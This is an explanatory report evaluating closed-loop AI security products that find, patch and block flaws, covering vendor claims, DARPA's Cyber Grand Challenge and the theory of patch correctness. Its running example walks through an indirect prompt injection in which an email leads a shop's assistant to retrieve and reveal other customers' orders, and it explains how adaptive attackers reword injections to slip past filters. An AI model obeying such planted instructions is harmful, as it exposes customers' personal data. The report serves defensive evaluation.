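# Closed-loop AI security platforms: automatic discovery, automatic fixes and runtime blocking of prompt injection

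## What a closed-loop AI security platform is

A closed-loop AI security platform is a product that finds exploitable flaws in software, fixes them, and blocks attacks while the software runs. The results of discovery guide the fixes, and blocking protects the software until each fix is in place. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, do part of this work, and the protected software often contains a language model too. How far to trust such a product depends on whether machine-written fixes are safe to deploy without human review and whether the blocking still works against attackers who adapt to it.

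The name is recent. Data Theorem (2026), an application-security company in Palo Alto, California, gave it to a product on 30 June 2026. The design was already in use ten years earlier, when machines did all three jobs without human help at a contest in Las Vegas.

### One flaw, followed through the loop

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service assistant on a language model. The assistant reads incoming emails. When a customer asks about a late parcel, it queries the orders database through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program uses to request data or actions from another. The shop has instructed the assistant to discuss only the sender's own orders, but a flaw in the API lets it return the name, address and contents of any order, regardless of who requests them.

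That missing check is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working input or program that uses it. Outsiders cannot call this API, so the attacker goes through the assistant. The attacker sends an email that asks about a parcel and also tells the assistant to look up other people's orders and put them in its reply. This is prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in content that the model reads, such as this email. It is direct when the user types the text, as a visitor could if the shop also offered the assistant in a chat window.

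The injection and the missing check form an exploit chain, a sequence of weaknesses that together cause harm none of them could cause alone. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* describes the same problem in browsers. One flaw lets an attacker's code run inside the browser's sandbox, a walled-off area, and a second flaw lets the code escape.

In the shop's case, discovery should report which API command lacks the check and how an outsider can reach it, and include a demonstration that the attack works. A list of suspicious lines of code would be much less useful, because someone would still have to work out which of them matter.

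The fix is a patch, a change to the program's code. A few lines can make the API check that an order belongs to the customer whose email the assistant is answering, and refuse to return it if it doesn't. Programmers usually submit such a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read and approve before it joins the main code. They also run the test suite, a set of automatic checks that the program still works (for instance, that a customer can still see her own order). In auto-remediation, software writes the patch, and in the fully automatic mode it also deploys the patch without human approval.

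In that mode, the only safeguard before a patch reaches customers is a validation gate, a set of automatic checks that the program builds, the known exploit now fails, the tests pass, and a fresh scan finds no flaws. A patch that passes is *plausible*, but it is *correct* only if it removes the flaw for every input and keeps the intended behaviour. For example, the API might accept either an order number or a tracking number, while the new check covers only order numbers. If the known exploit used order numbers and nobody wrote a test for tracking numbers, the patch can pass the gate and leave the database exposed.

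Runtime blocking inspects the live application's inputs, outputs or actions. One method uses a detector, which vendors often call a guardrail. This is a classifier or model that labels text as an injection or as harmless, and it might stop the attacker's email before the assistant reads it. Another method, out-of-band enforcement, uses a fixed rule in ordinary code outside the model. The rule might refuse any attempt to open a second customer's orders while the assistant is answering one email, and it works the same way however the attacker words the email.

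### What a patch cannot remove

A correct patch removes the API flaw but leaves the assistant open to prompt injection. A language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates commands from material to read, so there is no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct. An attacker could still try to make the assistant promise a refund that the shop does not owe. He could also plant instructions in a message that a real customer forwards, and have the assistant send that customer's address elsewhere. The ownership check would pass because the customer does own the order.

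Closed-loop platforms handle these two problems in one product. Data Theorem justifies this by arguing that every risk in the OWASP LLM Top 10, a widely used list of risks in language-model applications, can be exploited through an API, so an API security product is a natural place to stop them all. The argument has some merit, since the stolen orders in the example do pass through the API, and a control there can limit the damage. But that control leaves the model as easy to mislead as before.

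Engineers who run such systems keep the two apart. *AI Finds the Holes*, a post on the engineering blog Tech Trenches, describes one automated reviewer for ordinary code changes and another for changes that touch model code, because the failures differ. In the same setup, any model that queries a database gets a read-only credential. In the shop, this would stop an injected instruction from cancelling orders, but it would not stop the leak, which only requires reading data.

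### Static and adaptive attackers

Testing a block is harder than testing a patch against a known exploit, because the result depends on the attacker. Static attacks come from a fixed set written before the defence being tested existed, while an adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to that defence. If the shop tests its detector on a thousand injection emails from last year, it learns only how the detector handles those emails. A real attacker whose first message fails can reword it, translate it or move it into an attachment, and keep trying.

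The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of either attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 test cases and succeeds exactly once in 40 of them, the rate is 4% of attempts but 40% of cases. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who needs to get in only once, and a rate reported without its denominator is of little use. Because a shop could reduce its attack success rate to zero by refusing every email, a detector is also measured by its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it blocks.

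### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The contest in Las Vegas tested all of this on conventional software and involved no language models. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, wanted machines that reason about programs without human help. DARPA's *CGC Rules* (2014) said such a machine should produce signatures for vulnerability scanners, signatures for intrusion detection, and security patches, which correspond closely to finding, blocking and fixing.

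Seven machines competed in the final of the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge on 4 August 2016, cut off from their makers and all outside networks. Over 96 rounds they received small programs that nobody had analysed before, each with at least one planted vulnerability. Each machine attacked the other six and defended its own copy of each program by submitting a replacement program, a network filter or both. The machines wrote 421 replacement programs, according to Kerner (2016), *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem*.

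The organisers set out the scoring in Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), *House Rules*. For each program in each round,

score = availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the replacement failed functional tests or ran slowly. Security was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of rivals that the machine had successfully attacked. The score was the product of these three terms, so a patch that broke the program earned nothing, however secure it was. Deploying a patch also caused a full round of downtime.

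The contest used both kinds of attacker, at different stages. In the 2015 qualifying round, the organisers ran ready-made attacks against each patched program, some from the programs' authors and some from other entrants. In the final, each machine could download its rivals' patches and filters from the previous round and build a separate attack for each opponent. Price and colleagues dropped the program authors' attacks for the final because they expected those attacks to stop working once the machines began replacing their programs.

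A message on a security mailing list, *DARPA CGC Recap*, describes an exchange between two machines in the final. One machine broke into a service and stole protected data, disguising the memory address it was reading from. The defending machine deployed a patch that stopped injected code from running in that part of memory. The attacker got around the patch by rebuilding its exploit from fragments of the program's own code, but the new exploit sent the address undisguised. The defender then added a crude filter that matched the first few bytes of the address, and the exploit failed. The exchange took less time than good human experts would need to carry out the first attack. However, this is an informal account of a single exchange, and the filter might well have failed if the attacker had disguised the address again.

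Price and colleagues found that most teams avoided filters like that one. Some explained afterwards that they could not predict how much a filter would slow their services and feared the penalty. Automatic patching also caused problems. At least two teams badly slowed their own services with flawed replacements, and one team's machine left replacements in place after the referee had reported that they no longer worked. The organisers found no case in which a team exploited a hole that a rival's patch had opened by mistake, but this is limited reassurance because the machines broke into only 20 of the 82 programs.

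In DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), programme manager Mike Walker claimed "clear proof of principle", which was suitably modest. The winning machine, Mayhem, crashed after round 40 and won on the lead it already had. Its co-creator David Brumley wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them* that the commercial version mostly pointed out problems for human experts to fix. DARPA later returned to the idea with the two-year AI Cyber Challenge. *PatchIsland* (2026) says competing systems had to find and patch flaws in real open-source projects without human intervention. The two main scoring criteria were discovery and patching, and did not include blocking.

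### Flaws found and flaws patched

Vendors now give a more urgent reason for closing the loop, that AI finds flaws faster than people fix them. Data Theorem's *AppSec in the AI Era* supports this with a figure from the research firm Gartner, which found that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The company argues that runtime controls must "carry the load" until the patches arrive.

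Gartner was repeating a figure from Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, which Anthropic published on 7 April, the day it announced the model. The vendor's version omits the reason they gave for the figure. Anthropic was sending its most severe findings to professional reviewers before telling the maintainers (the people who look after each open-source project), and this long process kept the number of patches low. The 1% therefore reflected Anthropic's own checking and reporting at least as much as how quickly anyone wrote fixes.

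Later counts allow a better comparison. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* gives Anthropic's numbers for 22 May, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives those for 2 November. The November count also includes findings from other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
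| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The last row is the fairer test of maintainers, and even there seven in eight reported flaws have no known patch. The slogan oversimplifies the cause of this gap. Anthropic says that human review limits how much it can report, and outside firms have so far examined about one in six candidates. Maintainers are also short of time. Some asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWEEK's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, which put the average time to fix a serious flaw at about two weeks.

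VulnCheck, a security company, gives a harsher reading in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for securing important software with the model. VulnCheck counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, against the 629 on the dashboard. It also counted about 1,650 ledger entries marked as duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received findings from Anthropic's scanner without the usual human check. They rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Anthropic's headline accuracy, 94.2% of findings confirmed as valid, covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, and the curl result is a reason not to assume the same accuracy for the rest.

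These numbers are only indirect evidence for a company considering a closed-loop platform. They come from open-source projects that receive reports from outsiders, whereas the company owns its code and can assign people to fix it. Google, for example, had patched all 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic reported, according to Anthropic's account in Kumari. Not every open flaw leads to a break-in, either. VulnCheck knows of attackers using two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic.

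Developers are getting less time to fix flaws before they become public. Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious flaws reported from January 2027 onward, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic reasons that if one model can find a flaw, another will probably find it soon.

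## What vendors' documents say about the three stages

Vendors describe closed-loop platforms in launch posts and product pages, which explain what a product is meant to do, and in technical documentation, which explains how to set it up and is usually more open about limits. Both are good evidence of features, default settings and intended use, but poor evidence of effectiveness, because the vendor chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. They sometimes contradict each other, and the technical documentation is then usually more reliable.

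This section focuses mainly on Data Theorem because it sells products for all three stages and makes the strongest claims about automation. Harness, which sells tools for building and deploying software, offers a similar set of products and documents them in more detail.

### Discovery

Static analysis examines code without running it. Dynamic analysis sends inputs to a running program and observes the results. Binary analysis examines the compiled program that customers install when the source code is not available.

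Data Theorem's *AI Security*, the company's main product page, describes an engine called ARCANE that combines these methods with a language model. The customer submits a compiled app or the address of an API. ARCANE decompiles the app, turning it back into readable code, and removes whatever the model does not need. The model then looks for weaknesses that can be combined into an attack. ARCANE tries each combination against the running software and reports the ones that work.

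The page's example starts with three findings that a conventional scanner would rate as low severity. Debug symbols left in a mobile app help an attacker understand its code. A line of text in the app reveals an API address. A gap in certificate pinning, the check that an app is talking to its maker's genuine server, makes it easier to intercept the app's traffic. The fourth finding, of medium severity, is an API command that does not check who is calling it. Together the four expose customer data, and a team that fixed its most severe findings first would reach them late. The example is a fair argument for looking at chains of findings, although repairing the missing check alone would protect the data.

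Trying each chain also helps reduce false positives, a serious problem for scanners built on language models. Harness (2026) cites tests by the telecoms company Comcast, a participant in Anthropic's Glasswing programme, in which 44% of critical and high-severity findings were false positives. Testers confirmed only about a third of the findings in either category as exploitable. Data Theorem also runs dynamic tests on static findings to discard false positives and findings in code that never runs.

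*OpenAnt* (2026) describes an open-source system that follows a similar sequence. It splits a codebase into small units and keeps only those that an outsider can reach, which cuts the code to analyse by up to 97%. A model then judges whether an attacker with realistic powers could exploit each candidate flaw. Finally, the system builds an environment for each exploit and runs it in a sandboxed container.

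A successful attack shows that a flaw is real, but a failed one is weaker evidence that there is no flaw, because the exploit may have been clumsy or the test account may have held no data worth stealing. Data Theorem promises "no guesses in your queue" but does not report how many real attack chains its filter discards.

Harness notes that the same language model can also produce different findings from the same code on two runs. Data Theorem addresses this by turning every proven exploit into a fixed check that its scanner repeats on each new release. Harness starts with a conventional scanner and uses AI to sort the findings. In Harness's own benchmark on a set of Java programs from OWASP, the sorting cut false positives from 454 to 95 and the total number of flagged cases from 1,746 to 1,381. Subtracting the false positives leaves 1,292 real flaws before sorting and 1,286 after, so the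 sorting lost only six.

Harness does less well on missing authorisation checks, the kind of flaw in the shop's orders API. It reports 99% precision, so almost every alert was real, but 71% recall, so it missed nearly three in ten of the real flaws. These figures are self-reported and come from 390 test cases, but they are still far more informative than the "98.4% Accuracy" that Data Theorem's *AppSec AI Agent* advertises for automatic triage without giving a method or test set. A tool that dismissed all of 1,000 findings would be 98.4% accurate if only 16 of them were real.

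### From finding to patch

Triage decides which findings to fix first. Harness combines a severity score, an estimate of how likely attackers are to use the flaw, and reachability, which it traces down to the individual vulnerable function. Data Theorem ranks proven chains highest and lets staff ask an AI assistant what to fix first.

The next step is to find the faulty line. The flaw in Data Theorem's demonstration is almost the same as the shop's. An API command returns any order to anyone who supplies its number. Data Theorem's static analysis tool traces the proven exploit to line 42 of orders.py.

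In this demonstration, Data Theorem leaves the patch to the customer's own coding agent, a program such as Claude Code, Cursor or GitHub Copilot that uses a language model to edit code. Data Theorem sends the agent a brief containing the line of code to change, a test to run, and instructions to limit the lookup to the signed-in user and refuse everyone else. The agent changes the line, passes the test and opens a pull request.

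The quality of the patch therefore depends partly on a model that Data Theorem does not supply. The company argues that a small, fast model is enough, because the brief already contains the research and the agent only has to apply a known fix. This saves money, but it makes the patch depend heavily on the brief. If the diagnosis is incomplete, a small model following narrow instructions seems unlikely to detect the gap.

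The fix in the demonstration requires source code, because it changes line 42 of orders.py. This qualifies Data Theorem's claim in the launch announcement that all three capabilities work "without the need for source code", although ARCANE may well find a chain in a compiled app.

The validation gate is the least clear part of the process. In the demonstration, the agent runs the supplied test before it opens the pull request. The replay of the original attack comes later, and a successful replay closes the finding. Data Theorem does not explain where the replay takes place. ARCANE attacks running software, so someone must first build and start the patched version. The replay can stop a bad patch from reaching customers if that version is a private test copy, but not if it is the live application, where customers are already using the patch when the replay begins.

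This ambiguity might not matter much with a human reviewer, but in the fully automatic mode it could mean that one supplied test is the only check before deployment. The launch documents do not mention whether the customer's own test suite has to pass, or whether a patch that causes trouble can be undone automatically. The supplied test and the replay also come from the same diagnosis, so both could pass while a route that ARCANE missed, such as the shop's tracking numbers, stayed open.

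*AutoFix*, a page in Harness' technical documentation, describes a feature of the same name that is off by default and drafts fixes for the ten most severe code findings in each application. One AI agent generates attack inputs, a second turns them into test cases, and a third changes the code, guided by those tests. Other agents check the packages the new code depends on, restructure the code where necessary and review the result.

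Harness warns that AutoFix's suggested fixes may contain syntax errors. In many languages, building the program would catch such errors, which suggests that AutoFix does not always build its suggestions before showing them. Harness also warns that a fix may change what the application does, leave the flaw in place or introduce new problems, and tells users to review every suggestion. The company's August launch post describes a newer Remediation Agent that checks fixes in the customer's build pipeline, the automated sequence that builds and tests software, but doesn't explain how that agent relates to AutoFix.

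Harness gives no failure rate for these problems. Data Theorem's launch documents don't include a rate of correct fixes or a comparable list of warnings.

### Where approval sits

Data Theorem offers automatic fixing "with no human required in the loop", but it expects most enterprises to keep human approval for their most critical code, and supports that choice. For customers who want full automation, it fixes the code and pushes the change to production. In the product demonstration, the pull request either merges automatically or waits for a reviewer, depending on the customer's choice.

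This leaves the customer to decide which code is critical, which is difficult when pieces of code depend on each other. A shop might require approval for changes to its payment code but let the platform change a date-formatting library without approval. If the payment code uses that library, a bad patch to the library can still break payments.

Harness has two fixing agents, one for the existing backlog and one for newly disclosed flaws, and both require approval at the pull request. SiliconANGLE's *Harness launches AI agents that triage and patch vulnerabilities* (2026) confirms that developers approve the fixes before anything ships. The "automatic" mode described in the AutoFix documentation automates only the opening of the pull request. By default, later scans also amend open AutoFix pull requests, so a reviewer who returns to one should check whether the code has changed.

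GitHub keeps the same boundary in its Agentic Autofix product, where the customer decides what to merge. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, GitHub vice-president Marcelo Oliveira says the agent reruns GitHub's detection engines and the project's tests. He accepts that GitHub is accountable for the quality of its suggestions. GitHub reports a higher fix rate with an earlier version, though a fix rate alone does not show that the fixes were correct.

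The interviewer asked what happens when an agent can open 2,000 pull requests overnight. Oliveira replied that GitHub groups fixes into campaigns and lets the customer set the pace. He also advised security chiefs to first remove duplicates and rank findings by risk, so that they don't just replace a backlog of alerts with a backlog of pull requests. This is sensible advice, but someone still has to review the pull requests.

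According to Checkmarx's *AI Triage & Remediation*, the user also reviews and merges the change. Aikido, another security vendor, is closer to Data Theorem's automatic mode. Its *Auto-Merge Autofix Pull Requests* says that a fix on the code-hosting service GitLab merges once the customer's pipeline succeeds and the merge checks finish. For Microsoft's Azure DevOps, Aikido strongly recommends that customers set their own rules for when a pull request may complete. On Bitbucket, another code-hosting service, someone still has to click the merge button. The checks a fix must pass before merging therefore depend largely on what the customer has already set up, and they are weak in a project with few tests.

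Approval works differently in a product that only blocks. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Runtime Security* describes part of Prisma AIRS, which inspects the traffic of AI applications and blocks what it classifies as an attack. Nobody can approve each block while a customer waits for an answer, so the security team decides what to block in advance, when it sets the policies.

| Product | Where a person decides | Automatic checks on a fix | Blocks attacks on live software |
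|---|---|---|---|
| Data Theorem | At the pull request, or not at all in automatic mode | Supplied test and replayed attack | Yes |
| Harness | At the pull request | Customer's build pipeline | Yes, with virtual patches |
| GitHub Agentic Autofix | At the merge | Fresh scan and the project's tests | Not described |
| Aikido auto-merge | When switching the feature on | Customer's pipeline and merge checks | Not part of this feature |
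| Prisma AIRS | When setting policies | No code fixes described | Yes |

The makers of coding agents are also moving into this market. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* discusses a product that Anthropic announced on 20 February, and describes it as part of a trend in which these companies sell tools to find vulnerabilities that their own assistants might have written. Such tools compete with the discovery stage, but a company that adopts one still needs to protect software that is already running.

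### Virtual patches

A virtual patch is a firewall rule that rejects requests that could exploit a known flaw, without changing the flawed code. The rule usually runs in a web application firewall (WAF), which filters traffic to an application. Wallarm's *Virtual Patching* describes rules that block either all requests to a vulnerable endpoint (an address where an API accepts requests) or only specific ones. Blocking all requests is reliable but takes the feature offline. The feature keeps working if the rule blocks only specific requests, but whoever writes the rule must be able to tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

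Harness claims it can shield production within minutes of finding a flaw through API testing. The platform creates a virtual patch and deploys it to the company's own firewall, and the patch is removed when the permanent fix ships.

According to Harness' technical documentation page *Custom Signatures*, only findings that the product marks as eligible can receive a virtual patch. The patch's rule works only with the firewall from Traceable, an API security company that merged with Harness, and only where the customer runs Traceable's software. That software can block a request if it sits inline, directly in the path of the traffic, but it can only monitor if it sits out of band and receives information about the traffic.

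The patch also applies only in the environment where the scan found the flaw. Many companies scan a private test copy to avoid disturbing customers. The virtual patch would then cover the test copy and leave production exposed. The promise to shield production within minutes therefore holds for a company that scans production itself, has an eligible finding and runs the firewall inline.

Missing authorisation checks are hard for any such rule to handle, because a request for someone else's order differs from a request for one's own only in the order number. To tell them apart, the rule has to compare the order's owner with the person making the request. According to the same Harness page, customers can write rules that compare two attributes of a request or response, but only in the monitoring and testing modes. The page does not make clear whether automatically generated patches have the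 same restriction.

Data Theorem says its API product detects abnormal traffic and has the customer's WAF block the client that sent it until the fix ships. This approach has a weakness in the shop, where the client that calls the orders API is the shop's own assistant. The assistant handles every legitimate enquiry, and it also sends the request when a prompt injection steals an order from the database. Blocking it therefore stops customer service as well as the theft.

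Data Theorem's *API Protect*, a page in the company's technical documentation, describes three ways to observe traffic. Customers can build an SDK (a software component supplied by the vendor) into their application, install agents that receive a copy of incoming traffic, or use an extension for Amazon's Lambda service. The integration sends what it collects to Data Theorem's platform for analysis. An agent that receives only a copy of a request cannot stop the original, so the first attack has probably gone through by the time the platform identifies it. An SDK inside the application could in principle hold a request until it gets a verdict, but the page does not specify whether Data Theorem's does.

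### Filters for prompt injection

A prompt-injection filter can only inspect text that passes through it. This makes its position important, and vendors have chosen several.

Mend's SDK runs inside the application and inspects the input before the language model receives it and the output before the application uses it. It checks only the input for prompt injection and can raise an alert or block the prompt when it finds a match. AccuKnox's *Prompt Firewall Overview* describes a proxy that all traffic between users and the model must pass through. The proxy can block a message, mask parts of it, or let it through and record it. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* describes a check that runs at the edge of Cloudflare's network, so customers do not have to change their application's code.

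A filter on the shop's website is the easiest to install, but it may miss the attack because the email containing the malicious instructions could reach the assistant through the shop's mail server. A proxy that inspects only what users type could also miss it. An SDK placed immediately before the model can check the email, as long as the developers send emails through it as well as chat messages.

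Palo Alto Networks also inspects tool calls, the requests that a model makes to other programs such as the orders database. Even if the filter misses the email, it might catch the assistant requesting the orders of a customer who had not written in. The company advertises protection against more than 30 types of prompt injection and jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules). That figure counts known categories and doesn't measure how often an attack gets through when the attacker keeps rewording it. The page's only precise accuracy figure, 99.58%, is for detecting malware. The page includes no false positive rate for prompt injection and no test against an adaptive attacker.

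Data Theorem's launch documents have the same omissions. *AI Security in the AI Era* lists prompt-injection detection in both the company's mobile product and its API product, but doesn't explain how it works. The API Protect documentation, which describes the product as it was before the launch, covers areas such as authentication, encryption and bots. It doesn't mention prompt injection or give error rates for any of its detections.

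Harness has the clearest mismatch between a product page and its documentation. Its product page, *AI Firewall*, says the firewall blocks prompt injection in real time. Traceable's *AI Firewall Policies*, which documents the same firewall, lists three actions for a rule: monitor, disable and mark for testing. Monitoring records a threat without blocking the request, and new or updated rules start in testing. Customers may be able to turn on blocking elsewhere in the product, but someone who followed this page alone would log attacks without blocking them. Techzine reported that the firewall was still in beta when Harness introduced it.

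Starting in a testing mode is reasonable, since a detector that blocks from the first day may turn away genuine customers before anyone has measured its false positive rate. Buyers should check which mode a filter is in, because a demonstration with blocking on may not match what they install.

A smaller company, Bltz AI (2026), claims to repair the AI application as well as filter its traffic. It tests an application with simulated attacks, applies automatic fixes and then recalculates a safety score out of 100. In its internal evaluations, a medical diagnosis agent's score rose 33 points to 93. A banking chatbot and a code assistant each gained 16 points, reaching 84 and 100 respectively. The company summarises its gains as roughly 10 to 25 points, although the medical agent gained more. It does not describe the fixes or the tests behind the score. A score of 100 presumably means that the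 code assistant did as well as this scale can measure, not that it would resist every prompt injection.

### The connections between stages

A closed loop differs from three products sold together in that each stage gives the others information. The documents best describe the path from discovery to fixing. Data Theorem's discovery stage gives the fixing stage a working exploit, the faulty line of code, a description of the change and a test. The fixing stage then returns a patched application to discovery, which replays the attack and keeps a permanent check for later releases.

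The documents explain less clearly how discovery leads to blocking. Data Theorem says that once it finds an exploit, it blocks the attack at runtime. But the mechanism it describes detects abnormal traffic, which doesn't require knowing about any particular exploit. The company does not explain how a proven exploit chain becomes a blocking rule. Harness is more concrete, because its virtual patch comes from a specific scan finding and protects a specific endpoint.

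Removing a block also has to be coordinated with deploying the fix. If the rule is removed when a developer merges the fix, but the new version reaches the servers an hour later, the application is exposed for that hour. Harness promises to remove the block when the fix ships but doesn't describe the signal that triggers removal. Data Theorem keeps its protection on afterwards as a backstop, which avoids the gap, but a rule that nobody removes can keep blocking legitimate requests.

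The weakest connection is from blocking back to discovery. An attack in production is evidence of where the software is weak, and a platform could use it to start a new search for flaws. Data Theorem's AI assistant can report to staff what the runtime products blocked that week, but the launch documents don't describe any process for turning those events into new scans, so a person apparently has to do it.

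### From days to milliseconds

Data Theorem claims that it cuts exposure to zero-day vulnerabilities "from days to milliseconds". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has released a fix. Data Theorem lists the claim under automatic fixing, next to its engine for patching open-source components, and does not say when the measured time starts or ends.

For a flaw that the platform repairs in code, the natural definition is

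exposure = time to discover + time to write the fix + time to test it + time to deploy it.

Suppose a scan finds the shop's API flaw six hours after an attacker could first use it. The coding agent then writes a patch in three minutes, testing takes ten minutes and deployment takes twenty. The flaw is exploitable for 6 hours and 33 minutes in total. Writing the patch instantly would shorten that by only three minutes.

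A language model is unlikely to write a fix in milliseconds. Harness tells users that an AutoFix suggestion may take several seconds to appear. Deployment can take much longer. Harness cites an industry survey in which a finished fix could take more than a week to reach production. Fully automatic approval would remove part of that delay, but the software would still have to be built, pass its tests and restart.

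The only specific millisecond figure in Data Theorem's product pages is on a sample screen in *AI Security in the AI Era*. The screen shows a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, beside the message "AI-Generated Patch Applied in 120ms". The 120 milliseconds might be the time needed to insert a patch the company had prepared earlier, or to change a version number in a file. Both are possible in that time, but neither protects customers until the application is running the new code.

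The claim makes more sense if it refers to blocking. A firewall can check a request against an existing rule in milliseconds, and Data Theorem elsewhere describes customers as exposed "until the first block, not the next release". But the figure would then cover only the time spent checking one request once the rule is in place. It would leave out the time needed to discover the flaw or notice the attack, create the rule and send it to the firewall. Harness claims that a comparable process takes minutes.

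Data Theorem could run a fairly simple test to measure how long a new flaw stays exploitable in production. It would introduce a flaw into a customer-sized application, then record when an exploit first works against production and when every production server blocks it. The launch documents include no such measurement.

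## What theory says about tested fixes and text filters

A vendor's tests cover only the flaws and attacks that someone thought to try. Theory shows that passing tests cannot in general prove a fix correct, and that for many policies no filter can block every forbidden text without also blocking harmless ones. These limits don't determine how often a product fails in practice, but a company can use simple arithmetic to work out how accurate the product's checks must be before it can rely on them.

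### Plausible and correct patches

Let D be the set of all inputs a program might receive, and for each input x let S(x) be the set of acceptable results. Let T be the finite set of inputs that the validation gate tries, including the known exploit. If p(x) is what the patched program does with x, then

p is plausible if p(x) is in S(x) for every x in T;

p is correct if p(x) is in S(x) for every x in D.

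For the shop's orders API, an input includes who is asking and what the database holds at that moment. S(x) is a set because several results may be acceptable. For example, if someone asks to see a stranger's order, the API can return either "access denied" or "not found".

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between passing a particular set of tests and behaving as intended on every input. Some researchers, including those behind *ComPass* (2026), instead call a patch correct if it is equivalent to the developer's own fix. This gives them something to compare with, but developers make mistakes too. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a significant fraction of developers' patches left the underlying defect in place. Hardly anyone writes S down in full, so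 a repair tool usually gets only a partial description of the intended behaviour. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) lists tests, assertions and known vulnerabilities as the forms this description takes.

If D contains any input outside T, a patch can handle every input in T correctly and still fail on others. The shop's patch that checks order numbers but not tracking numbers does this. Adding tests shrinks the untested part of D, but a gate can try every input only when D is very small, as with a function that takes a single yes-or-no setting.

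The usual way to check a patch is to replay the exploit and run the test suite. Wang and colleagues call these checks "complete but not sound", meaning that they never reject a good patch but can pass an unsafe one. Calling them complete is generous, because a test may depend on details of one particular fix. For example, a test that expects "access denied" would reject an equally good patch that returns "not found".

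The software that runs the tests can also give misleading results. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of early repair tools that found some test setups checked only a weak proxy for the correct output. In tests on the PHP programming language, the setup relied partly on the newly patched software to check that software's own results.

### What a scanner can prove

The gate also rescans the patched code, and a scanner can analyze many inputs at once instead of trying them one by one. Rice's theorem (1953) limits this kind of analysis. If a property concerns what a program does rather than how its code looks, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

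"Never shows a customer someone else's order" is such a property. Suppose a perfect scanner for it existed. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q in isolation and then shows a customer someone else's order if Q finishes. The new program leaks an order exactly when Q finishes, so we could use the scanner to determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the perfect scanner cannot exist.

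The theorem still allows a scanner that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that rejects some safe programs to be sure of catching every unsafe one. A team can also prove a restricted property of one program. If the shop's code fetches every order through a single function, and that function compares the order's owner with the customer before it returns anything, a proof can cover requests by order number, tracking number or any other means. It would not show that customers can still see their own orders. The team also has to state the property exactly before proving it. The gates that vendors describe rely on tests and scans rather than proofs.

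### How many passing fixes are correct

Without a proof, a company has to ask what share of the fixes that pass the gate are correct. Suppose that 26% of candidate fixes are correct, a figure from an experiment on machine-written security fixes. Assume also that the gate passes 95% of correct fixes and 30% of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 candidates:

| | Candidates | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
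| Correct | 260 | 247 | 13 |
| Incorrect | 740 | 222 | 518 |
| Total | 1,000 | 469 | 531 |

Only 247 of the 469 passing fixes are correct, or 53%. In general, if c is the share of candidates that are correct, a the share of correct fixes that pass and f the share of incorrect fixes that pass, then

share of passing fixes that are correct = ca / (ca + (1 − c)f).

For 95% of passing fixes to be correct, f has to fall from 30% to below about 1.8%, so the gate could let through only 13 of the 740 bad fixes. Passing every correct fix would barely help, raising the share of passing fixes that are correct from 53% to 54%. A better patch writer would help more, since 76% of passing fixes would be correct if half of the candidates were correct and the gate stayed the same.

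*P2Patch* (2026) gives some idea of how weak real gates are. Its exploit-writing tool treated each accepted patch as a new target and looked for another way to exploit the same vulnerability. Across 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the tool got past accepted patches in 41% of runs. This roughly matches the 47% of wrong fixes in the example, although the 41% counts runs rather than patches, and a failed search doesn't show that a patch is correct.

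Weak automatic checks also hide differences between tools. Wang and colleagues compared Kumushi, their own repair tool, with OpenAI's Codex, and the automatic checks did not distinguish between them. Experts then compared the patches for 144 flaws that both tools had plausibly fixed, without knowing which tool had written each one. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and saw no difference in 37.

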